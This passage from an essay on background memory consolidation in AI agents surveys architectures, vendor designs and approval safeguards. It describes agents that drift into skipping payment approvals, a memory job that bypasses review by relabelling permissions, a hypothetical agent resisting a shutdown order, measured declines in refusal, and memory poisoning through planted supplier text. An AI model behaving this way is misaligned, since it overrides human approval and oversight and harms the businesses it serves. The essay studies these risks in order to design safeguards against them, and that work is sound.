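where r is the reward just received, Q′ is the estimate for the next chosen operator, α is the learning rate and γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the invoice agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it pays without asking, α is 0.1 and no later reward matters. Starting from zero, the value of paying without asking is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n such payments. If asking has a steady value of 0.5, paying without asking overtakes it after the seventh payment, when its value reaches 0.52. At no point does the agent decide to stop asking.

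Soar limits the damage by using these numbers only when the other preferences leave the choice open. Laird points out that designers therefore do not have to rely on reinforcement learning to avoid dangerous situations. For example, a rule that prohibits unapproved payments over 1,000 euros would remove "pay" from the candidates, even if "pay" had a value of 0.99.

That veto still depends on what counts as an approval. Chunking could produce a rule that marks all invoices from one supplier as approved. The prohibition covers only unapproved invoices, so it would no longer match that supplier's invoices, and Soar would withdraw the veto. An auditor would still find the prohibition unchanged in the agent's memory.

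ACT-R adopts new rules more gradually. It gives a merged rule a low *utility*, the number that helps decide which rule fires, and raises that utility each time the agent learns the same rule again. The new rule replaces the old pair only after enough repetitions. This filters out one-off errors but not consistent ones, and an agent that had seen 40 approvals would have had more than enough repetitions for the new rule to take over.

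Both architectures also give each memory an *activation*, a number that grows with recent and frequent use. Like a retrieval ranker, activation influences which memories the agent retrieves, because the memory module favours memories with high activation and never returns those whose activation has fallen too low. In ACT-R, a very active memory can even enter an empty buffer without a request. Another form of retrieval blends all matching chunks into a weighted average. If a supplier's past invoices were for 800 and 1,200 euros and had equal weight, the agent could "remember" an invoice for 1,000 euros that never existed.

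Laird describes a "wall" between the agent's ordinary knowledge and background numbers such as activation and utility. The agent's rules cannot read these numbers and can influence them only indirectly, for example by rehearsing a memory. The wall protects the background bookkeeping from the agent's own reasoning, which is the reverse of protecting the agent from background processes by banning direct writes. Laird suggests that future designs might let an agent read these numbers, perhaps to judge how far to trust a memory, but sees more problems with letting it change them.

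### What a strict ban would remove

If designers required a decision for every lasting change, Soar would keep its semantic memory but lose automatic episode recording, chunking and reinforcement learning. ACT-R would lose nearly all its learning. It would also have to decide whether to strengthen a memory each time it used one, and that decision might involve memories that needed strengthening. These architectures are therefore a poor precedent for strictly banning direct changes by background processes.

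These architectures are a better precedent for limiting what each automatic process can write. The process that maintains activation can change only a number attached to an existing memory. Soar's episodic memory copies the contents of the top state without interpreting them. Chunking is the most similar to the nightly job because it writes general rules, but it derives each rule from a recorded trace of what happened. Learning also cannot change how the modules connect.

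This suggests a clearer boundary than the one between facts and permissions. A nightly job could copy the 40 approvals into the memory store, each with its invoice number and date, without asking anyone. A sentence summing up all 40 is a generalisation, so the job would have to propose it and let a reviewer decide, as some current platforms allow. Software can check that a copy matches its original, but only someone who understands the business can judge a generalisation. A designer could also exempt standing instructions from ranking scores, so that the agent always sees them.

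The comparison with Soar and ACT-R is limited because neither was designed to contain an untrustworthy component. Soar's designers wanted coherent behaviour, and ACT-R's wanted a realistic model of people. The rules in both architectures are also explicit, unlike the parameters of a language model that runs a memory job. A central step that handles one thing at a time can slow the whole agent down.

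### Writing to memory as a chosen action

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply these ideas to agents built on language models. They compare a language model to a system of rules that rewrite text. A classical rule turns one string into another, while a language model continues a text by choosing among possible continuations according to their probability. They argue that if the two are alike, the controls researchers developed for rule systems may also suit language models.

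Their framework, CoALA, divides an agent's actions into external ones, such as sending a message, and internal ones. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning creates new content in working memory. Learning writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose and evaluate actions, then selects one external action or one learning action. The agent thus chooses a memory write the same way it chooses to send an email or make a payment. In Du's equations, the writing procedure U runs after every step, whatever the agent has chosen, whereas CoALA makes writing one of the actions the decision-maker π chooses from.

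For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, sets itself a task, writes a program to accomplish it, runs the program and examines the result. If the task succeeded, Voyager selects a learning action that adds the program to its library of skills. If not, it revises the program and tries again. This check keeps failed programs out of the library, but it would not detect a program that succeeded by doing something users would object to.

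Sumers and colleagues also recommend that designers set read and write access for each kind of memory. In their example, a shopping assistant can store new conversations with customers, but it can read and not change the list of goods and its own code. It could therefore record that a customer asked for a discount, but could not change a price.

An agent can select a write without anyone having examined it. Sumers and colleagues note that many early language agents proposed an action and carried it out without evaluating alternatives. The agents in *The Memory Trap* chose to write their overly broad notes, and the notes still made them less safe. CoALA also allows work outside the cycle. Its creators suggest deferring learning to the end of a conversation to keep decisions simple, and observe that developers train an agent's language model on a schedule. A nightly memory job started by a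 timer is even further removed from the cycle, because the agent at work never selects the job's writes. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) says the framework leaves questions of human oversight open. A designer who adopts CoALA still has to decide which learning actions need a person's consent.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

CoALA treats an agent's code and the weights of its language model as *procedural memory*, its knowledge of how to do things. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to this memory much riskier than storing facts or experiences, because it can easily introduce bugs or "allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions". Voyager's new skills affect only what it can do in the game, but a change to an agent's procedures for learning or decision-making would affect how it handles everything that comes later. Sumers and colleagues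 call such changes risky for both the agent's functioning and its alignment.

The danger is greatest when the central step can change. Suppose the invoice agent's code sends every new permission to a reviewer. A background job proposes changing the code to skip review for "routine" entries, and the reviewer accepts this as a sensible way to save time. From then on, the job can create permissions without review by labeling them routine, and every change still follows the correct procedure.

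Some language agents now learn new procedures for learning or decision-making, though Sumers and colleagues knew of none in 2023. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with modern agent systems, including 42 chosen for particular mechanisms. An agent reaches the highest level of their scale when experience changes how it will select or control its actions in future, and merely storing text doesn't qualify. They place AgeMem, which manages memory, and SCALAR, which learns skills, at this level. Their review also covers systems that search for better workflows. They found no system that combined Soar's isolated substates, different types of impasse and compilation of results into rules. They also found none that, like LIDA, combined a limited workspace, a broadcast and learning about what to admit.

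A Soar agent can learn new rules but cannot alter the step that chooses among them. That decision procedure is part of the underlying program, written in C and C++, which the agent cannot access. Even the learning rate for reinforcement learning stays fixed once the agent starts. The designer of a language agent could set a similar limit by letting the agent add skills to a library but not change the code that approves new skills, memories and permissions. That code would be kept in files that neither the agent nor its background jobs can write to.

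## What happens when a background job rewrites an agent's memory

Designers can keep approval code out of a memory job's reach, but not the memories, because the job exists to rewrite them. An agent that only adds notes soon has outdated ones beside the new ones. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, recalls that his agent reported a vendor's approval as pending a week after he had cleared it. Consolidation should replace such a note. But it can also delete a rule that still applies or record a guess as a fact, and the agent can't tell from the note alone whether the change was correct.

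### The steps of a consolidation run

The background job runs when a timer goes off, when the agent has handled a certain number of messages, or when nobody is using the agent. The job is usually a language model with its own instructions. It reads the existing notes and, in some systems, the *transcripts* (full records) of earlier sessions. Transcripts help when two notes contradict each other, because the notes alone don't show which one is wrong.

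The job then merges, corrects and drops notes, and may add new ones. One night's changes to the invoice agent's memory might look like this:

| Change | What the job reads | What the store contains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Two notes: "This supplier invoices on the 1st" and "Invoices from this supplier come at the start of the month" | "This supplier invoices on the 1st" |
| Correct | A note naming Jonas as the supplier's contact, and an email from yesterday naming Mira | "The supplier's contact is Mira" |
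| Drop | A note that invoice 2207 is waiting for a signature, and a record of its payment | Nothing about invoice 2207 |
| Add | Three sessions in which the payment program rejected dates with slashes | "Write dates with hyphens in the payment program" |

A simple program could check the third change against the payment records. The second is harder to check because whether Mira is the new contact depends on who really sent the email, and the corrected note no longer mentions an email.

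Some jobs edit the memory store directly, while others write a new version beside the old one. According to the Substack newsletter kenhuangus, Anthropic's job takes one memory store and 1 to 100 earlier sessions, runs for minutes to tens of minutes, and produces a separate store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced.

The new notes have no effect until the program puts them in the agent's context window. Some notes load at the start of every session, along with any mistakes in them. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, an index to the other notes, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's research on memory.

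The agent has to look up everything else, and the lookup can miss relevant entries. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before it had seen the task. The right rule was available on 154 occasions, and the agent received it on 40 of them. A bad note can therefore go unread for weeks, and a company that checks the agent's behaviour only the morning after a run may see nothing unusual.

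### Who edits the memory at Letta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Letta is a company that grew out of MemGPT, a research project on agent memory. *LEDGER* (2026) describes MemGPT as a system in which the model edits its own memory through function calls while it works. In April 2025, Letta released *sleep-time agents*, a design that divides this work between two agents. The main agent talks to the user and can search older records, but it has no tools for editing the blocks of memory that stay in its context window. The background agent has those tools. The user doesn't have to wait for the memory edits, but none of them appear in the main agent's reasoning, so a supervisor has to read the background agent's text as well.

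OpenAI has moved ChatGPT's memory in the same direction. *Dreaming* explains that the first version, from April 2024, saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that drew on the chat history. The version it began to release in June 2026 bases the whole memory system on this process. It combines information from many conversations into one memory state, including details that users mentioned in passing and never asked ChatGPT to remember. Users can read a summary of this state, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. But something that the summary omits may still influence an answer.

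Anthropic lets both the agent and a background job write to memory. Its agents take notes as they work. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled job called dreaming, which reviews these notes and past sessions, then either updates memory automatically or leaves the changes for a developer to review. Because the job reads the sessions of several agents, it can find recurring mistakes and shared preferences that no single agent could notice. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the launch on 6 May. Bronsdon credits Hermes Agent, a program by Nous Research, with introducing dreaming before either company.

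A strict ban on direct writes would affect these three designs differently. Anthropic's agents could still take notes without the job. Letta's main agent would have memory blocks that nothing could update, unless Letta gave it back the editing tools.

### Gains from having memory and gains from rewriting it

The idea of using an agent's idle time comes from *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a paper by researchers at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley. They split mathematics problems into a context, which the model received in advance, and a question, which came later. In the meantime the model could draw conclusions from the context that it might need:

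c′ = S(c)

a = T(q, c′)

Here S is the idle-time work, which turns the context c into an expanded version c′, and T is the later step that answers the question q. With this preparation, the model reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation at answering time. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on another. When several questions shared one context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict.

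The context in these problems stayed true. The paper therefore supports preparing answers during idle time, but an agent's memory job also has to detect when something is no longer true.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports tests closer to this task. In one, Claude answers a series of questions by searching a database. After each attempt, it learns the correct answer and may write a note for later. Every question opens a new session, so Claude carries over only its notes. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that with memory, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833.

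These large gains are evidence that memory helps, but they provide little evidence about background jobs because Claude wrote the notes itself during its sessions. The quality of the notes also depended on the model. The older Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, whereas most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and explained how Claude knew it was right. When the researchers told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only failures, both models lost most of the benefit.

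Anthropic also let Claude play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had 10 files and four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts the two folders at about 978,000 and 43,400 characters. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the comparison can't show that it played better because it kept fewer notes. But the records do show that managing notes took steps away from play. At one point, Sonnet 3.7 spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game.

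#### The false map note

Another part of the *Pokémon* experiment did test a background job. To reach the next city, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance leads back to the road before the mountain, and the player can jump down it but not climb back up. Claude used the Pokémon Center as a landmark and wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side. When Claude left the Center, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it fell down the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had ended up there by walking too far west.

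The researchers then ran the dreaming job on this folder. The job compared the notes with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, Claude crossed Mt. Moon and reached the city. When the false note was left in place, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to the previous town and never reached the city.

This is a single case, and the transcript happened to contain the evidence needed to identify the false note. During play, Claude had interpreted each new observation to fit that note. The job read the whole history at once and found that the observations disagreed with it. Cerruti and colleagues found a similar advantage for writers that read the full history of permissions at once. For a company, this is an argument against simply switching the nightly job off, since the main reasoning stream produced the false note and the background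 process removed it.

#### Building a guide to 350,000 files

Consolidation can also produce something new. Anthropic gave Claude about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had acquired, and had the dreaming job build a wiki, a set of linked pages about their contents. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the files. The researchers then scored answers to 25 questions:

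| What Claude could use | Share of scoring criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search in the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

The finished wiki alone was less useful than plain search, but combining them gave the best result and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. This test had only 25 questions, so a few answers could shift the percentages, but a second test found a difference in the same direction. On 24 questions about company mergers, most of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone.

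On tasks where the answer was usually in a single document, the wiki gave no clear advantage. In one case, it grew to 1.77 times the size of the documents it was meant to condense. These results support keeping the original records even after a job has summarised them, because the summary works best as a guide to the records.

#### When the facts change

The clearest evidence for removing old notes comes from a test that Bronsdon reports, in which the facts changed after the agent had learned them. An agent without memory scored 0.309. An agent with append-only memory, which never removes notes, scored 0.210, as did one that replaced each entry with the latest version. An agent that retired outdated notes scored 0.950.

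Outdated notes give an agent a wrong answer to use, whereas without memory it would have to find out or guess, and would sometimes be right. The test was a "full reversal", which is the worst case for old notes, and most offices don't change all their facts at once. Bronsdon's newsletter also has a sponsor that sells agent memory, though the figures come from a separate study. Even so, a score below that of an agent with no memory is hard to dismiss, and a designer who bans all background edits has to provide another way to retire old notes.

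The companies' own reports of success are weaker evidence. OpenAI says that, in evaluations it designed itself, dreaming improved how well ChatGPT recalled facts about users and gave a "substantial lift" on questions where the passage of time affects the answer. Anthropic quotes its customer Harvey, whose agents draft legal documents, as finding in its own tests that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. A sixfold rise is possible only if the agents completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. Their memories included workarounds for problems with file types and particular tools, and an agent that fails because of one such problem can improve a great deal from a single note.

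### Losing dates, sources and conditions

In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory contains "You're going to Singapore in July" before a user's trip. After the trip, the background process changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants in Singapore now that the user is back in California.

This is useful as long as the user did travel. If the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the same rewrite would turn a plan into a false report that the trip happened. The old note would have been outdated but still recognisable as a plan, whereas the new one looks like something the user confirmed. The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way if its background job changed "The head of finance will approve this on Friday" to "The head of finance approved this on Friday". It would be safer for the job to record that the date has passed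 and that nobody has confirmed the approval.

Updating facts is difficult for memory systems in general. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a benchmark of changed facts on which Mem0 scored 18 out of 100 and Zep scored 7. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and lets the model add, change or delete them. Zep stores each fact with the period in which it was true and uses the model to find contradictions. Zep's low score suggests that storing dates isn't enough to produce correct answers. The paper also cites a system that maintained its own memory within a fixed size. Its accuracy on updated facts fell from 68% to 28% as conversations became 24 times longer.

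How the memory presents an old value can matter as much as whether it keeps one. In *Ground Truth First*, a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when the memory stored each version of a fact as a separate dated entry, and 79 when the memory gave the history in ordinary prose. The model sometimes used the old values it saw in the separate entries. A job recording a changed spending limit might therefore do better to write "The limit was 1,000 euros until 3 March and is now 500" than to store two dated limits.

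*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) sorted the errors of memory systems by type and found that the sharpest systematic failure was the loss of provenance. Most systems were also poor at reconstructing when, why and in what order facts had changed, scoring below the 77% that a model achieved by reading the full history. Adding correct time labels to the sessions one system retrieved raised its overall score only from 68.3% to 68.8%. Losing provenance and losing the history of changes make each other worse. If a note gives the limit as 500 euros but no longer shows who set it, a later job that finds a limit of 1,000 euros in an email cannot tell which source had the authority to decide.

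An old fact can return after the job has corrected it. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) examines what happens when an agent opens an old document that still contains a replaced value. If the memory always keeps the latest mention, reading the document restores the old value, but if it never restores old values, it misses cases in which someone deliberately went back to an earlier setting. The job therefore has to go by when somebody made the statement and whether it was a decision or only a copy of an earlier one, rather than by when the agent read it.

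Conditions disappear most easily when a job combines many sources in one place. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to write a legal briefing from a set of contracts. Several agents building a wiki of the contracts wrote to a shared table of terms at the same time. They overwrote each other's entries, summarised terms badly and left some out. A briefing based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Claude then reviewed the failure and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki, so that each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. The next briefing covered more of the facts.

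The same change would help with permissions, because quoted approvals keep their amounts and dates. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that summarising, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts can change whether earlier records still count as valid evidence. For example, if two managers have to approve a payment and each has left a note approving it, a job that treats the notes as duplicates will erase one of the approvals.

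### How new beliefs change an agent's goals

The errors so far concern facts, such as where a building stands or who approved a payment. Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* concerns an agent's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. Its example is an agent that comes to count AI systems as people.

Herd compares an agent without memory to an office worker who can't form new memories, and who can follow written instructions but never learns the common mistakes and exceptions. Companies therefore have a strong economic reason to let agents learn. What an agent learns then affects what it does. Herd argues that a conclusion that wouldn't change anybody's actions would not seem worth remembering. Most stored conclusions, such as the belief that reports belong in a certain folder, only help the agent reach the goals it already has,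 but some change what those goals apply to.

The redefinition of "person" belongs to this second group. Suppose an agent's goal store contains the rule "do not harm people". If a supervisor asked the agent to shut down a faulty helper agent, it would normally do so. But if a memory job had written "AI agents are a type of person" to its store, the rule could count against the shutdown. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. Another child learns that lying can get them what they want. Both children's behaviour can change without them acquiring a new basic value.

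Preventing such learning would be best, but Herd doubts that anyone can separate it neatly from the learning that makes agents useful. A filter that looks for words such as "person" or "harm" would miss the belief that a supplier is reliable, which could still lead the invoice agent to skip a check. Herd also notes that an agent that reflects on its beliefs and values may make them more coherent, which could help or harm alignment depending on what it ends up believing and valuing.

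The "person" example is still hypothetical. Experiments since the essay have measured narrower changes, mainly in whether agents refuse harmful requests or stay within their permissions.

#### Measured declines in safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* tested a coding agent that learned from its own earlier work. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this learning to 54.4% afterwards, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had retrained the model's weights, so the difference came from the experience that the system supplied to it.

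*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reports such declines after harmless tasks too, both in agents that use the web and in those that act in a physical or simulated environment. One likely reason is that successful tasks mostly produce notes about how to get things done. An agent that has handled only ordinary requests has many examples of acting in its memory but none of a good refusal. A consolidation job that keeps what was useful would increase this imbalance.

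These studies compare agents with and without accumulated experience, regardless of which part of the system recorded it, so they don't show how much of the decline comes from background processes. To isolate the effect of a nightly job, researchers would have to give two agents the same sessions, run the job for only one, and test both on risky requests. Anthropic's *Pokémon* case has roughly this design, but it measured progress in a game. A job that checks notes against transcripts might even make an agent safer by removing false permissions, as the job in the *Pokémon* case removed the false landmark.

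Chen and colleagues separate two judgements that memory systems tend to combine. In slightly simplified form, they describe learning as

Δₜ = P(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

δₜ ~ π(Δₜ, uₜ, cₜ)

Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δₜ)

The agent A has carried out a task, leaving a record τ and feedback f. The procedure P produces a set Δ of possible changes to the agent. A policy π selects one change, δ, or none, based on an estimate u of each change's usefulness and a condition c, the evidence that the change is safe and authorised. The procedure U then applies, revises, ignores or quarantines the selected change.

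The invoice agent's "pre-approved" note has a high u because it reduces the number of questions asked, but it fails c because nobody authorised it. Chen and colleagues therefore insist that a change should not be used more widely just because it worked. They add that even a change that satisfies c has only passed the checks the designers thought to include.

### From one bad session to a lasting note

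An agent reads emails, web pages and shared documents written by many people it doesn't work for, some of whom may be trying to influence it. During the session the agent may ignore such text, or it may act on it once and do limited damage. But the text stays in the transcript, which the memory job later searches for anything worth keeping. If the job records the text as a fact or a preference, it will reach future sessions that have nothing to do with the original source.

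Chen and colleagues describe a process in which the text gains influence at each step. An observation can become evidence, evidence can become an instruction, and an instruction can become a standing rule about which tools the agent may use. They distinguish permission to store something from "activation authority", the stored item's right to influence a later decision. For example, a company may want its agent to keep a supplier's email on file without letting that email change where the agent sends money.

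A bad session can have lasting effects even without an attacker. Claude's false landmark began as an ordinary mistake, and the user in *The Memory Trap* who tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation may mean only that afternoon's chores. A job that reads several agents' sessions can also spread one agent's error to the others. If an agent misreads a policy on Monday and the job adds the misreading to a shared store that night, every agent that uses the store may follow it on Tuesday. Tuesday's sessions will then contain many examples of agents acting on the misreading without trouble, and the job may count them as confirmation on its next run.

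Deleting the original note does not undo the misreading. By the time somebody notices it, the job may have merged it with two correct notes, mentioned it on a wiki page and used it to write a general rule. Chen and colleagues point out that an attack needs only one path to succeed, while a repair has to cover every place from which the bad content could affect the agent again. They found little evidence on how well current systems repair these later notes, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

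If the company keeps the transcripts, it can discard the damaged memory and have the job rebuild it from them. But the transcripts also contain the text that caused the problem, so the rebuilt memory may contain the same note unless someone identifies the bad session and excludes it.

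## Holding memory changes for approval

A bad note does little damage if someone rejects it before any agent reads it. Under proposal and commit, a memory job can still search old transcripts and correct an error like Claude's false map note, but a separate reviewer decides whether its changes take effect. How well this works depends mostly on where the job writes and who reviews the changes.

### Two write settings for Anthropic's dreaming job

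Anthropic's developer guide *Dreams* says that the background job works on a copy of the agent's memory and that the original store is "never modified". A developer can then attach the finished copy to future sessions or delete it.

The technical reference accompanying Anthropic's *Dreams* documents two settings. The job writes its result to a copy of the store under create_new, the default, and to the original store under update_existing.

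Neither document has a date. The reference listed update_existing on 12 October 2026. The guide is more recent, because it mentions Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic may have withdrawn the setting in between, or the guide may describe only the default. Anthropic warns that this part of its platform, a research preview, may change without the usual notice period, so a company should check the setting before relying on having a copy.

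The two settings give an overseer different options:

| Situation | create_new | update_existing |
|---|---|---|
| The job is running | Watch its work and cancel it | Watch its work and cancel it |
| The job has finished | Compare the two stores, test the agent with the new one, and correct single notes before using it | Read the changed store, which agents may already be using |
| The result is bad | Delete the new store and keep the old one | Restore an earlier copy, if the company has one |
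| The job fails halfway | Inspect the unfinished copy while agents use the original | Repair the original, which now contains unfinished changes |

A job might remove two notes about a supplier and fail before writing their replacement. With update_existing, the agent would start the next morning without the old notes or the new one.

A copy protects the agent only if somebody examines it. A script could attach every new store as soon as the job finishes, leaving the company with a backup but no review. A company can make the in-place setting, update_existing, harder to use by withholding permission to write to memory stores from the program that starts the nightly job. Anthropic's system refuses an update_existing request if the program's credential, the key that identifies it, lacks that permission.

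Developers can also give instructions to the job, such as to keep certain content unchanged. The invoice company could ask it to leave every approval exactly as the finance department wrote it. But the language model running the job may not follow the instruction, so somebody still has to check the result.

Copies can go out of date. If other agents add notes to the original while the job runs, the copy may lack them, and a developer who replaces the original with the copy would lose those notes. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) solves this problem in a memory system called Memory-TCG. Each proposal records the latest event available to the job. If the history contains newer events by the time somebody accepts the proposal, the system rejects it as stale.

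### Who approves a change

Anthropic's guide leaves the decision to the developer. A company could also give it to the main agent, a second model, a member of staff or a fixed rule. They would probably treat the "pre-approved" note differently:

| Approver | What it can judge well | Probable decision on the note |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent | Notes about its own work, such as a date format | Accepts it, because it sees the same 40 approvals as the job |
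| A second model | Contradictions between a note and the records behind it | Rejects it if its instructions tell it to check what each approval covered |
| A person in finance | Whether anyone meant to grant a standing permission | Rejects it after reading it carefully |
| A fixed rule | Exact copies, missing fields and protected files | Holds it if the job tries to put it in the permissions file, but may admit it as an ordinary note |

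The main agent at least reviews the note in writing, so a supervisor can read why it agreed. But the agent's task is to get invoices paid, and the note makes that easier, so the agent has a reason to approve it.

A second model reviewing the note has no invoice to process, but it may still share the main agent's blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer. It may also read text that someone wrote to influence it. For example, a supplier could end every email with "head office has confirmed this arrangement", and the model might treat that as support for the note.

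The person in finance knows what the approvals were for, but that knowledge helps only while the queue is short enough for them to read each entry properly.

A fixed rule can't be persuaded, and it applies the same check to the thousandth change as to the first. Because it can't judge meaning, it is best used to decide which approver reviews each change. It could accept exact copies of payment records immediately and send any change to the permissions file to a person. The rule should go by which file the job is trying to change, because the job itself writes labels such as "fact" or "permission".

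### Linking each note to its evidence

An approver can't check a proposed memory such as "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" without knowing where it came from, so the proposal needs to include its sources. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory system in which every derived note must point to at least one original record, such as a transcript, a program's output or a person's comment. The system marks a note without enough support as "requires review", and a gate keeps it from the agent. The background job can change the status of derived notes but can't alter or delete the original records.

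Singh used this system to test memory in programming agents, not to test approval. The benchmark has 60 exercises, each with three sessions. In an early session, a reviewer might require all future exports from one module to carry a certain marker. In the last session, the agent must produce such an export from a request that doesn't mention the marker, so it succeeds only if its memory has kept the marker exactly. Singh ran every exercise three times with each design, for 180 attempts per design.

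In a follow-up study, an agent succeeded 21 times without memory, 82 times with exact copies of earlier events, and 83 times with both copies and derived notes. Mem0, set to store text literally, reached 97 successes. The first study also found no clear difference between copies alone (89 successes) and copies with derived notes (95). These results make holding derived notes for review less of a drawback, because the agent can work from exact copies in the meantime. However, most of the exercises reward exact wording, which favours copies. Waiting for derived notes could hurt performance more on tasks that require an agent to combine many documents, such as Anthropic's wiki tests.

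Singh planned to measure the provenance gate's effect by running the system without it, but did not run that comparison. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that holding back unsupported notes helps. Even the planned comparison might not have settled the question, because the measure of harmful memories was zero for every design. Such tests are worth running because a sensible safeguard may not work as expected. A version of Singh's system that used only derived notes succeeded 80 times with its step for repairing contradictions and 88 times without it, though Singh draws no causal conclusion from the difference.

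This kind of gate would also admit the "pre-approved" note, which links to 40 genuine approvals. The links prove that the approvals exist, but someone still has to notice that they don't amount to a standing permission.

An attacker may also interfere with the links. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) presents an attack that defeats records of where data came from. Its defence instead logs each decision the system makes to allow or deny something. For the invoice agent, such a log could show that the system refused to treat the note as permission on Monday, even if the note reappeared on Tuesday with a more convincing origin.

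### Undoing a change

Approvers make mistakes, so the company needs a way to undo changes they approved. In Memory-TCG, accepting a proposal adds an event to the history and produces a new version of the active memory. Reversing the change adds another event and leaves the earlier ones in place. The system can then rebuild any version by replaying the history, and an investigator can see both the mistake and the correction.

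dos Santos Filho is frank about the gaps in this record. The software writes "assistant" as the actor even when a person has triggered the change. Agents can declare a name, but nothing verifies it, and the program itself filled in some of the older names. A company that has to prove that its head of finance accepted a change would need a login or signature that the agent can't produce. There is also a repair routine that rewrites the whole history file, without a backup, when certain events lack identifying fields. A supposedly permanent history is only as permanent as the maintenance code allows.

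Restoring an earlier version of memory can also bring back something the company deliberately removed. Suppose the head of finance withdraws a buyer's permission on Wednesday. On Thursday, a developer discovers a bad note and restores Tuesday's memory, which removes the note but also brings back the buyer's permission. *ClawMMU* (2026) treats restored checkpoints as a special problem of agent memory and aims to keep withdrawals in force after a restore. One way to do this is to keep a list of withdrawn permissions outside the memory store and apply it to every restored version.

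Restoring a memory store also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken outside it. If the agent has paid a forged invoice, the company has to recover the money by other means. This is a reason to review permissions in advance, even where rollback works perfectly.

### Putting new notes on probation

A system can keep a plausible but not yet certain note on probation, where it stores the note and shows it to reviewers but doesn't let the agent act on it. Memory-TCG has a "shadow" mode in which people can inspect a proposal before it alters active memory. It also separates confirmed links between notes from possible ones. If two notes merely use similar words, the system records a possible link, which no similarity score can confirm.

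It is hard to decide when a memory change's probation should end. A month without problems is weak evidence that the change is safe, because rare problems may not appear in that time, just as a test set of 100 invoices will usually contain no forgery. Seeing several agents repeat the same memory is no stronger evidence, because agents that share a memory store repeat each other's errors.

dos Santos Filho tested the effect of such echoes on artificial histories. One simple method kept the newest statement on each topic, whether it was a decision or a passing mention. It retained none of the current decisions, because a later mention had replaced each one. A second method was identical except that only an explicit decision could replace another decision, and it retained them all. The test data stated which entries were decisions, however, and real conversations rarely do. When dos Santos Filho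 gave Memory-TCG six pairs of statements without such labels, it found only one of the three real contradictions.

A better condition is confirmation from separate sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* requires at least two independent principals to confirm a memory before it gains authority. A principal is a person or system that the software can identify, and two principals are independent if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separately managed organisations. Forty emails from one supplier would therefore count as one source. This rule guards against a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many people.

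The agent should also be able to see that a note is in doubt. Memory-TCG originally listed possible conflicts after everything else. In one test with 480 facts, the decisions and events filled the space of 4,096 tokens, so none of the 40 real conflicts fitted. When dos Santos Filho reserved a fifth of the space for conflicts, all 40 appeared, along with six false alarms, and the agent still received every decision. With less space, though, reserving a part for conflicts pushed out some current decisions.

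### Letting only an orchestrator change the state

A version history is incomplete if a process can edit the notes without leaving an entry. dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, closes this route for programming agents with *event sourcing*. In this design, the program stores every change as an event and calculates the current state from the events:

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

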